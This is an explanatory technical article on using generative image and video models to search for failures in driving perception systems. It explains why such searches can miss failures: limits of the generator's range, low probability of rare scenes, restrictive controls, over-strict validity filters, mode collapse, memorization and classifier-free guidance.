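# Failures that generative test models cannot produce: limited coverage in the testing of perception systems

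## How generative models are searched for perception failures

In generative testing of a perception system, engineers use a trained image or video model to produce scenes, run the perception system on those scenes and keep the ones it gets wrong. They do this mostly for driving systems, where the failures that matter are rare and often too dangerous to stage on a road. The search can find a failure only if the image or video model can produce the scene in which it happens.

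### Detectors and their failures

The *detector* is the perception model under test. It usually takes a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of distance measurements from laser pulses) and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score. YOLOv8, a detector common in driving research, can return thousands of boxes for a single image, so when Weissl, Riccio and colleagues tested it in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), they looked only at the five most confident boxes.

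A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong class, or report something that isn't there. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) used generated images to produce all three errors. In one image, the detector labelled a car as a truck and also reported an airplane.

What counts as a failure also depends on thresholds that people choose. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested a lidar system that tracks vehicles and predicts where they will go. They counted a failure when the system lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or when the predicted path ended more than 15 metres from the real one. They write that, in practice, manufacturers and policy makers should set these thresholds.

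A tester needs the right answer to tell whether an output is wrong. People can label the scene in a real photograph, but a generated picture doesn't record a real scene, so the tester uses the *intended label*, which is what the generator was supposed to draw.

### From random numbers to sensor data

A *generator* is a trained model that produces images, video or other sensor data from two kinds of input. The *conditioning* is what the tester specifies, such as a text prompt, boxes for the objects, a map or a first frame. The *latent* is a set of random numbers that determines everything else. Generators can be built in several ways, and each gives a search something different to adjust.

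A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a latent vector into an image, and the other learns to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, only the first network is needed, and it produces an image in a single pass. Nearby latent vectors usually give similar images, so a tester can change an image gradually by taking small steps through the latent space. Mimicry, a test tool that uses a GAN called StyleGAN, blends an image's latent vector with one from the class that the model under test ranks second, which moves the image toward the boundary between the two classes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also works in StyleGAN's latent space, but changes individual image features to find which ones the model under test relies on.

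A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image to the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a few latent variables, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from a sample of that distribution. One term of the training loss penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and the other pulls the latent distributions towards a standard normal distribution. Because of the second term, a tester can generate a new image without the encoder by sampling from the standard normal and decoding the result. A conditional VAE also takes the class as an input, so a tester can request an image of a 7 and already have its intended label.

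Diffusion models start from noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images step by step until almost nothing else remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. Generation runs the other way: it begins with pure noise, which is the latent, and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image to save computation. Text prompts steer the content, and an add-on called ControlNet can steer the layout. It leaves the original network frozen and adds a correction to its layers:

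output = frozen layer + γ × control layer

A larger γ makes the image follow the control signal more closely, and at zero the add-on has no effect. The signal can be a segmentation map, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on.

A *driving world model* generates the future sensor data of a drive from a starting scene, the vehicle's planned motion and other controls. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The model samples a state from that distribution and uses it as the starting point for the next step. It relies on what usually follows what in its training data, rather than solving equations of motion. Example clips in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) show how much the controls matter. The model omitted or misplaced some of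 the other road users when it had no boxes for them, but drew them correctly when given the full sequence of boxes.

### One search, step by step

In a driving experiment by Weissl and colleagues, the tester picks a class, such as "car", and writes one prompt describing a road scene and another listing what to avoid. The tester also supplies a segmentation map from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. A version of Stable Diffusion trained further on road scenes then generates an image from random noise.

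YOLOv8 runs on the image. Before the search proper begins, the program checks that the intended class comes out on top in at least one of the five most confident detections. If it doesn't, the image counts as a bad generation. (This has an odd consequence: if the picture is fine and YOLOv8 misses the car from the very start, the check throws out a real failure.)

The program then computes a score by adding two terms: how much the pixels differ from the first image, and how far YOLOv8's class scores are from a wrong answer the tester has chosen. A low score means that the image has barely changed but YOLOv8 now gets it wrong. The program works out how the score depends on the settings of a trainable control network attached to the generator, adjusts them slightly to lower the score, then generates the image and runs YOLOv8 again. It is scheduled to repeat this step 2,500 times.

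Other tools keep this loop and adjust something else. GIFTbench maintains a population of diffusion latents, splices pairs of them together, adds noise and lets the best-scoring ones survive. Zarei and colleagues work on the noise directly:

new noise = noise + α × (gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the noise)

Here α is the step size, and a higher loss means a worse detection.

The comparison with the intended label can be unreliable, because a search that alters an image may also change what it shows. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to make only minor changes to an input with a known label and assume that the label still applies. Zarei and colleagues have a neater solution. They cut the vehicle out of a real photograph and have the diffusion model repaint only the surroundings,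 with prompts for conditions such as fog, glare, snow and dust storms. The vehicle itself doesn't change, so if the detector misses it, the new background is the cause. Of the images they generated, 6.58% caused a failure.

Getting both a convincing image and an accurate bounding box is harder when the generator draws the object itself. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) describes using generative models to add aircraft and other flying objects to images of the sky. The diffusion model's images looked good, but the bounding boxes extracted from them were inexact. Pix2Pix, a GAN, put the objects exactly where they belonged but got the colours wrong.

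### Random sampling, falsification and adaptive stress testing

The simplest search draws latents and conditions at random and checks whether the system fails on the generated inputs. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) used a conditional VAE in this way to test a classifier of handwritten digits that was 99.15% accurate on its validation data. It took 300,256 generated digits to collect 1,000 apparent failures. People reviewed these by hand and accepted 663; the rest had the wrong label or would have confused a human too.

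Random sampling is workable when a system fails once in 300 tests but not when it fails once in a hundred million, and mature safety systems are closer to the second rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts the alternatives by what they are designed to find. Here, x is everything the tester can vary, and p(x) is how likely x is.

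- *Falsification* looks for any x that makes the system fail. A cost function measures how close the system is to failing, and an optimiser drives the cost down. The loop above, with its score, is an example.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing x with the highest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system fails when x follows p(x).

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure by training a reinforcement learning agent to choose a disturbance at each time step. The agent receives the log probability of each disturbance as a reward, a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, and no further penalty once a failure occurs. Because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure earns the highest total reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for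 Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that the method was first used to test an aircraft collision avoidance system, and applies it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

Delecki and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to perception, using a physics-based model of rain on lidar instead of a learned generator. In a simplified demonstration without rain, the agent deleted 15 lidar points from the front of one vehicle at one moment. The detector then got the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. Across 123 recorded scenes with light rain, adaptive stress testing had a failure rate of 31.7%, against 22.1% for random sampling. In heavy rain the rates were 51.2% and 25.1%. An adversarial attack that ignored likelihood had a higher rate, 69.1%, but its disturbances were far more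 concentrated, with a mean local magnitude of 8.1% against about 0.04% for adaptive stress testing in heavy rain. Rain doesn't produce such concentrated disturbances, so the attack's higher failure rate is less informative than it looks.

Unlike random sampling, an optimiser can get stuck on one kind of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing kept producing the same types of failure, many of them crashes that no driver could have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search covered more of the failures.

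A search that uses a learned generator also needs a source for p(x). The convenient choice is the density of the latent, which for a VAE is a normal distribution. But "most likely" then means most likely under the generator, which may not match how often the scene occurs on a real road.

### From hand-built simulators to driving world models

Engineers have long run these searches in simulators built by hand, object by object, and many still do. *Fail2Drive* (2026) calls one of them, CARLA, the de facto standard for research on closed-loop driving, in which the system's own actions affect what it sees next. A hand-built simulator keeps a record of every object in the scene, so testers can always check what the perception system should have detected. Learned generators mostly lack such a record. Wang and colleagues checked 163 papers that implement world models and found only 6 with an interface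 for querying the objects or physical parameters of the running scene.

The idea of searching a learned space became popular around 2020. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and are hypothesized to lie close to a *manifold*, a surface of much lower dimension. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed to learn this manifold with a VAE and use it as the search space. They needed only 32 latent numbers to represent each image of a digit, but Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt SINVAD, a similar VAE-based tool, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Tools that use StyleGAN and diffusion models have since made searches over photographs possible.

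Driving world models then added time and interaction. *WM-Cov* (2026) lists GAIA-1, DriveArena and ReSim as representative systems. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo introduced a world model that produces camera and lidar data together (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's engineers can change the vehicle's route, the road layout, the other road users and the weather. The company built the model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 runs interactively at 720p and 24 frames per second, according to the NeurIPS keynote abstract *Genie 3*.

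Testers like generative models because their pictures look more like real camera data than those of most hand-built simulators. Testing with them can also take little time and hardware. Byun and Rayadurgam trained their VAE in five and a half hours on a desktop computer, then searched 300,256 digits in about six minutes and checked the results by hand in another 28. The models can also produce rare scenes on demand. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. The company argues that a model trained only on its own fleet's recordings would have learned from limited experience, whereas Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied set of videos. That is a good reason to expect wider coverage, but in the announcement Waymo supports it with showcase clips and gives no measure of what the model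 leaves out.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with practitioners, discusses a test platform that creates dangerous traffic scenarios and then renders them with a diffusion model. The practitioners were interested in the generative part, especially if it could also produce lidar data, but they worried about the complexity of the platform as a whole.

### The four scenario areas of ISO 21448

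Much of this work draws on ISO 21448, a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It addresses *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns the risk that remains when nothing in the vehicle is broken but the system, as designed, cannot cope with a situation. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that sets off such an error is called a *triggering condition*. A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, due to replace the 2022 edition, was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

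The standard sorts scenarios by two questions: does the developer know about the scenario, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour?

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers search for new failures to find the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3. When a search finds a new failure that leads to hazardous behaviour, the scenario moves to area 2, where engineers can assess it, change the system or restrict where it operates. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A hundred new failures that almost never occur on the road may matter less than one that occurs every week. They also cite the requirement that a developer show, with sufficient confidence,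 that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) found that the SOTIF standard specifies neither a technique for generating scenarios nor a metric for judging whether a set of them is good enough. They reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. Their review stops at the end of 2022, before most driving world models existed, but even with a better generator, the standard would still lack a metric for judging scenario sets.

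A team can examine a failure that its search finds, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret. Suppose a team runs its generator for a week, over every kind of weather and traffic it can think of, and the detector gets everything right. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system's safety grows with additional sampling when no failures turn up, and that people deem a system safe after "adequate exploration of the space of possible disturbances". Here that space includes only what the generator can produce. Area 3 may be small, the search may have been too short to support a strong statistical conclusion, or the generator may never produce the dangerous scenes. The team can't tell which from the search result alone.

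## List the ways a failure can be absent from the search

If the detector misses some scene on the road and the search doesn't report it, the generator may be unable to produce that scene, or may almost never produce it. The search may also use the generator in a way that rules the scene out. Or the generator may have produced the scene, and a filter discarded it before anyone looked.

A real failure is *expressible* if the generator can produce a matching scene when used the way the search uses it. A failure can be expressible with one set of prompts and starting images but not another, so a tester has to examine the whole search, not only the generator.

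### Scenes outside the generator's range

The *range* of a generator is the set of all outputs it can produce, for any latent and any conditioning. For most GANs and VAEs, the range has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. A colour image of 512×512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and a GAN may compute all of them from a latent of 512 numbers. Small changes to the latent can then move the image in at most 512 independent directions out of 786,432. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the outputs of networks built from affine transformations and the usual nonlinearities lie on a countable collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the latent. When the latent has fewer dimensions than the image, these surfaces take up zero volume in the space of images.

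A generator whose outputs fill zero volume in image space can still be useful for testing. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) points out that such a generator gives a natural image a density of zero with probability 1, so by that standard it misses practically every photograph. But a tester only needs an image close enough to the real one to make the detector fail for the same reason, and real images themselves lie near a thin surface. Whether the generator misses a failure therefore depends on how far the nearest image it can produce is from the real one.

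Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, call this gap *representation error*. They trained generators on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and used them to reconstruct faces from incomplete measurements. One GAN reconstructed a man without his glasses and beard, both uncommon in CelebA. Another completely failed to represent darker skin tones. A driving-scene generator could similarly replace a mobility scooter with an ordinary pedestrian.

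Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work on compressed images, so they are also limited by the decoder that turns the result into pixels. The autoencoder in *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a 256×256 image from 196,608 numbers to 32,768. Anything the decoder can't produce will be missing from the output, however good the diffusion model is.

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without generating anything. They took images containing words that a text-recognition program could read, encoded and decoded them, and ran the program again. On video at 256 pixels, resizing the frames alone left 76% of the small words readable. After a pass through Cosmos, a video tokenizer (encoder and decoder) from NVIDIA, 5.8% were readable, and a version with stronger compression left 0.45%. Small faces degraded too. Wu and colleagues didn't test distant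 pedestrians or traffic signs, but these also occupy few pixels and would probably degrade too.

Common quality scores can hide the problem. Yue and colleagues trained the same diffusion model on top of several tokenizers. The model averaged 60.1 on three generation benchmarks with the VTP tokenizer and 52.9 with FLUX.1's, yet VTP preserved 0.14% of small words and FLUX.1's preserved 52%. Their own tokenizer scored 63.9 and preserved 69%, so a tokenizer can do well on both. Average pixel error is no more reliable. *DriveTok* (2026) compares tokenizers for driving scenes by PSNR, a logarithmic measure of that error where higher is better, and lists values from 23.1 to 27.9 decibels. In tests by Wu and colleagues, UniTok had a lower PSNR than VA-VAE (21.2 against 22.9) but kept about twice as many small words readable.

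To check for a decoder limit, a tester can encode and decode a real image of the scene and run the detector on both versions. If a temporary speed-limit sign comes back as a smear, the search is unlikely to find failures that depend on reading it. This check also tests the encoder, so a different latent might still give a sharp sign. The tester can look for one using inversion, a search for the latent that best reproduces a given image.

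The remedy is a better decoder. *OpenViGA* (2025) reports fine-tuning a tokenizer and its decoder for driving scenes, and getting the most convincing images when all the training losses were combined. More data alone may achieve little. Wu and colleagues raised a tokenizer's small-word accuracy from 0.02% to 2.99% by halving the downsampling factor, but adding 230,000 text-rich images to the training set then raised it only to 3.42%.

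### Scenes the generator almost never produces

A diffusion model starts from noise with as many numbers as its output, so the dimension argument doesn't apply to it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that diffusion models with a deterministic sampler can reach any output from some starting noise, for almost all settings of their weights. Each step of such a sampler has the form

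next image = current image + step size × v(current image)

where v is the trained network. Its first layer is typically a normalisation, which rescales whatever comes in to a standard size, and this keeps the network's contribution bounded. To reach a target y in one step, the sampler needs an x that satisfies x = y − step size × v(x). The right-hand side always stays within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the x required. Repeating the argument backwards through all the steps leads to a starting noise.

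A latent diffusion model generates a compressed image that a decoder then expands, so in principle it can produce any image the decoder can output. When people say that a diffusion model "cannot" produce a scene, they usually mean that it almost never does.

The theorem gives testers little assurance, because it holds regardless of training and the reachable outputs include television static. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that the required input may be hard to find or highly atypical. For example, a list of 32,768 standard normal numbers has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 181, with very little variation. If producing a scene requires noise 10% longer than that, random sampling will hit it less than once in 10^137 draws.

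A search therefore depends on *coverage*, how much of the real distribution of scenes the generator produces with non-negligible probability. For example, a generator prompted for a busy motorway may draw upright traffic almost every time, even if it can draw a truck lying on its side across the road.

The cost of waiting for such a scene is easy to work out. If each sample shows it with probability q, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

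n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

so seeing a one-in-a-million scene at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about three million samples. At one image per second that is 35 days. The 300,256 digits that Byun and Rayadurgam generated would have had a 26% chance of including it. If the detector fails on only one in ten overturned trucks, the number rises to thirty million. And q is the generator's probability, which training can push far below the frequency on the road.

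Testers sometimes lower the odds themselves. Many GAN tools use *truncation*, which pulls each latent towards the average:

new latent = average + ψ × (latent − average)

A smaller ψ gives more realistic but less varied images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the effect on tests of an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Without truncation, 275 starting latents led to 13 failures that people confirmed as valid. With ψ at 0.5, 118 led to 16, almost three times the rate. But the confirmed images were more alike, as the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.424 to 0.338. A high failure rate is therefore poor evidence of good coverage.

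An improbable scene usually appears when the tester names it in the prompt, or late in a very long run. If new kinds of scene are still appearing when the sampling budget runs out, more sampling would probably produce others. Besides drawing more samples, the tester can search for these scenes by steering the model with prompts or optimising the noise.

### Scenes the search never asks for

A generator may be able to draw a scene that its controls give testers no way to request. If a layout model accepts only boxes labelled car, truck, bus, cyclist and pedestrian, testers can't request a loose horse. Free text is less restrictive, but someone still has to think of the horse. Starting scenes limit driving world models in a similar way. A team whose logs contain no level crossing can't start a drive at one, and a short continuation from an ordinary street is unlikely to reach one.

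Limited budgets also lead people to narrow the search in advance. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five test generators and used only one class per dataset to save computation. They chose the digit 5 for handwriting and house numbers, and pizza for photographs. That was reasonable for their comparison, but a safety test narrowed in the same way could search only for missed cars and reveal nothing about missed cyclists.

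A search can also miss failures because it stays close to its starting images. Riccio and Tonella note that tools which make small changes to existing images may explore only the regions around them and leave other valid inputs untested. These tools keep the changes small to preserve the intended label. SINVAD moves more freely through a latent space. People judged 90% of the house numbers it produced to be valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Testers who widen the search will need a better way to check labels.

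A tester can detect a stuck search by recording which parts of the latent space it has visited. Byun and Rayadurgam divide the range of each latent variable into sections of equal probability and count how many combinations a test set reaches. Eight variables with three sections each give 6,561 combinations, and the training images of handwritten digits reached 88.8% of them. With 32 variables there are about 1.9 quadrillion, so a tester would have to count combinations within smaller groups, such as pairs of variables, which give 4,464. Full coverage would still not supply a missing label or starting scene, because the measure covers only the latent space.

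### Scenes that a filter throws away

Test generators produce many invalid inputs, which automatic validity checks are meant to remove. Many of these checks learn what counts as valid from the training data, so they can also remove rare but real scenes.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) described an influential version of this check in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They trained a VAE on the same data as the classifier under test. The VAE gives each new image a reconstruction probability, which is high when the image is like the training data. To choose a cut-off, they ran the VAE on real examples from the classifier's domain and on images from an unrelated dataset, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and took the value that best separated the two. The check rejects any image that scores below this cut-off. They also added the reconstruction probability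 to the search objective to steer the search towards images that resemble the training data.

Dola and colleagues explain that a low score implies the classifier had too few training examples in that region. A classifier or detector is most likely to fail on inputs from such a region. For example, if the fleet recorded few cars so thickly covered in snow that only the windscreen shows, the detector may miss such a car and the filter may discard it, both for lack of the same examples.

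There is still a serious case for filtering. Dola and colleagues found that, by their check, an average of 42% of the tests from three older generators were invalid, and one tool produced only invalid tests. Engineers sorting through hundreds of meaningless images may stop using the tool. Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. In one example, they raised the share of the network's neurons that the tests activated from 69% to 81%. Adding the VAE to the search objective cut the average time to produce a valid test from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

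Dola and colleagues also suggest running the same kind of check on inputs to the deployed network, so that the system returns an error for unfamiliar ones. It would then make sense to test the network only on inputs that pass, provided that someone tests the check itself on a wider range. For a car, this argument holds only if the check runs on the road and the vehicle can respond safely to an error. Otherwise the detector will still have to process images like the snow-covered car, even if the filter excluded them from testing.

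To measure how often such filters are wrong, Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge whether generated images were valid and compared their answers with those of two automatic validators. The validators agreed with the people 78% of the time, but some results were much worse than this average. For handwritten digits altered by the tool DeepXplore, the validator of Dola and colleagues rejected 65 images that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. On ImageNet photographs, the validators accepted everything, including images in which people saw no real object. A filter of this kind may therefore discard few images from a search over detailed street scenes, but a tester has to check that.

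The choice of generative model also affects how many images are rejected. For one digit classifier, the VAE rejected under 1% of the images from a tool called DLFuzz, while a second generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them.

Some filters, such as the initial check of Weissl and colleagues, use the model under test and so can discard real failures. Merabishvili and colleagues accept an initial image only if the classifier labels it correctly, with enough confidence and a clear margin over the next class, although their adaptive method can recover some latents by truncating them.

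A team can check for a filtering loss by keeping the rejected images, running the detector on them and having people review a sample, especially of those on which the detector fails. If people can recognise what is in the images, the filter is too strict. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) offers a partial improvement by combining several image measures with active learning, in which people label selected examples. This method outperforms validators that rely on a single measure.

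### What a larger budget can fix

The 3/q rule extends to the whole search. Let q be the probability that a sample shows the scene, f the share of such scenes on which the detector fails, and a the share of those failures that the filter lets through. The search then needs about 3/(q × f × a) samples to have a 95% chance of reporting the failure at least once.

More samples help when q is small, but not when it is zero, as it is for a scene outside the range. q is also zero when no label or starting scene allows the scene, until someone changes the controls. If a search is stuck near its start, extra samples may help if the team uses them on new starting points. A filter with a fixed cut-off tends to reject the same kind of scene every time, so q for that kind of scene is zero or close to it, and a longer run mostly produces more rejects.

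| Reason | Symptom | Remedy | Does more budget help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene is outside the range | A real image of it loses the crucial object when encoded and decoded, or no latent reproduces it | Use a better decoder or a different generator | No |
| The scene is in the range but has negligible probability | It appears on direct request or very late in a long run | Draw more samples, steer with prompts or optimise the noise | Yes, at about 3/q samples |
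| The controls, starting scenes or search path exclude it | No available setting describes it, or all results resemble their starting images | Add labels, prompts and logs; restart from distant points | Only for a search that stopped early or got stuck |
| A filter discards it | People recognise real scenes among the rejects | Keep the rejects, run the detector on them and review a sample | No |

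## Check what training and sampling have removed

A generator may produce a type of scene far less often than it appeared in the training data, or never produce it at all. Some of this loss happens in training and depends on the training objective. Further loss happens during sampling, because the usual settings reduce variety to improve quality. A tester can often undo the sampling loss by changing these settings, but fixing a training loss usually requires new data or a new model.

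### How a GAN drops a rare kind of scene

The two networks of a GAN compete over a single number:

V = average of ln D(real image) + average of ln(1 − D(generated image))

D(x) is the second network's estimate of the probability that image x is real. Training adjusts that network to raise V and the generator to lower it. If a kind of scene makes up a share p of the real data and a share q of the generator's output, the best possible D is p / (p + q), and V then equals twice the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two distributions, minus ln 4. This divergence is built from a simpler one, the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

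KL(p‖q) = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all kinds of scene

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions p and q is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. It ranges from zero when the distributions are identical to ln 2, about 0.693 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), when they do not overlap.

Suppose that 99% of the training images show ordinary traffic and 1% show an overturned truck. The generator draws ordinary traffic perfectly and never draws an overturned truck. The mixture m is then 99.5% ordinary traffic and 0.5% trucks, so the divergence is

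½ [0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.005)] + ½ ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.0035 nats

That is half a percent of the maximum. A slight flaw in the road surface of every image can add more than that, so a generator with limited capacity may do better by perfecting the road surface.

The way the generator learns makes this worse, because it is corrected only through images it has produced. The discriminator may rate every overturned truck as certainly real, but a generator that produces no overturned trucks gets no correction from this. On ordinary traffic the optimal D is 0.99/1.99, close to the 0.5 that would mean real and generated images are indistinguishable, so training looks nearly finished.

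This is *mode collapse*, in which the generator omits whole kinds of example while its remaining outputs may look realistic. In theory, the objective still has its minimum where the trucks are back at 1%, but the pull towards that minimum is weak. The variant of the loss most people use in practice doesn't help much. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that its gradient is that of KL(q‖p) minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the missing trucks, that difference is about 0.003 nats.

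### Why other training methods cover more

Likelihood-based training minimises the average of −ln q(x) over the real images, which is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q). When the model omits the trucks, this divergence is infinite because it contains the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0). So a model trained this way has to give every kind of training image some probability. VAEs approximate this training by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood.

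Diffusion training has a similar effect. Its loss is the squared error of the noise prediction on the training images, so every image of an overturned truck contributes to the loss, whether or not the model can generate one. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a result that bounds the forward KL divergence, up to a constant, by this kind of prediction error summed over all noise levels. A model that denoises the real data accurately therefore cannot have dropped a large part of it.

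Forward KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a scene in the training data, but it can be small if the model only makes the scene very rare. If the model generates an overturned truck once in a million images instead of once in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.082 nats. If a scene that is one in a million in the training data falls to one in a billion, the divergence is about six millionths of a nat. By the 3/q rule, a tester would then need three billion samples instead of three million.

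A rare scene also contributes little to the training loss. If it makes up 0.1% of the images and the error is similar everywhere, halving the error on that scene lowers the total by 0.05%. There may also be too few examples to learn from, however heavily they are weighted. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues point out that for rare conditions, the network must learn a complicated function from almost no data. In one of their tests, the condition and the response were single numbers, and the response depended on the condition in a simple way. Even at the 90th percentile of the condition, which isn't very rare, a standard diffusion model got the distribution of responses wrong.

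### Heavy tails

Many properties of traffic have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The size of a crowd crossing the road may be one such property. Generators usually start from normally distributed noise and transform it with a smooth function, which makes these extremes hard to produce.

If a step of size 1 in one latent number changes a property of the scene by at most L, then moving that property t away from its value at the centre requires a latent at least t/L from the centre. The chance of drawing such a latent falls rapidly, roughly as exp(−t²/2L²).

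Compare this with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t. One value in a thousand exceeds 1,000, and one in a million exceeds 1,000,000. Suppose a generator reproduces this perfectly up to the one-in-a-thousand point and continues in a straight line from there, because it had no examples further out. Its one-in-a-million value is about 6,600. To reach 1,000,000, it would need a latent 300 standard deviations from the centre, which it will never draw.

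A network can learn a steeper function, but it needs examples from the tail to know how steep. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues got better results by choosing a noise distribution that already resembled the tail. Their tests used synthetic and financial data, so for street scenes the argument is a reason to check the extremes, not a measured result. (Pixel values themselves are bounded. The heavy tail is in what the image shows.)

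### Rare scenes that come out as copies

Even when a generator produces a rare scene, it may only be repeating a training image. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) examines where this happens. A diffusion model with unlimited capacity, trained perfectly, learns the training images with a little blur around each one. Where the images are close together, the blurs overlap and the model can produce something in between. The blur around an isolated image doesn't overlap with any other, so the model reproduces that image.

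Their criterion multiplies the number of training images, P, by the share s of the real distribution that lies within a fixed distance of a given point. If P × s is well above one, the model has neighbours to interpolate between. If it is well below one, there are almost certainly no neighbours, and the model copies training images.

Merger and Goldt tested the idea by training diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, starting from 1,000 images. They measured how isolated each training image was by its distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models copied isolated images more, and as the training set grew, copying disappeared from dense regions before sparse ones. In CelebA, the models copied portraits with hats more than portraits without.

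A generator that only copies its training scenes can miss failures that a tester needs to find. Suppose a fleet has six recordings of a truck lying across a motorway. The generator may return those six scenes with small changes and never show the truck at dusk or with a white trailer against a bright sky. A detector that handles the six scenes will pass the test, although it might fail on one of the missing variations.

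Prompting may make this worse. Merger and Goldt suggest that conditioning narrows the set of relevant training images, which leaves each one more isolated. So naming a rare event in the prompt, the obvious way to make it appear, could also make the result closer to a copy of a training image.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large driving models. The theory predicts a sharp boundary between copying and interpolation, but the experiments, which used small images, showed a gradual change. Rare scenes also aren't always sparse, because a rare kind of scene that always looks alike may have close neighbours. A tester with access to the training data can check whether the result applies by retrieving the two nearest training images for each generated rare scene and applying the one-third test, preferably with distances between image features as well as pixels.

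### Guidance

Most text-to-image models run with *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values give cleaner images that follow the prompt better. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the effect as approximately that of sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which the less common kinds of image are suppressed. In terms of w, the probability of an image x becomes proportional to

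p(x) × p(prompt given x)^w

Suppose the prompt is "a pedestrian crossing the road" and two images are equally likely without it. One shows a person in plain view, and the prompt fits it with probability 0.9. In the other, an umbrella hides most of the person, and the probability is 0.3. Without guidance, the hidden pedestrian appears a third as often as the visible one. With guidance at w = 7, it appears 3⁷ = 2,187 times less often. Detectors also tend to do worse on people who are mostly hidden, so strong guidance may remove the images the search is meant to find.

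*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance scale w from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recall and diversity on ImageNet. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts that strong guidance reduces variety in the overall scene when applied early in sampling, and in the details when applied late. In one example with strong late guidance, the flying cars over a futuristic city looked nearly identical across images.

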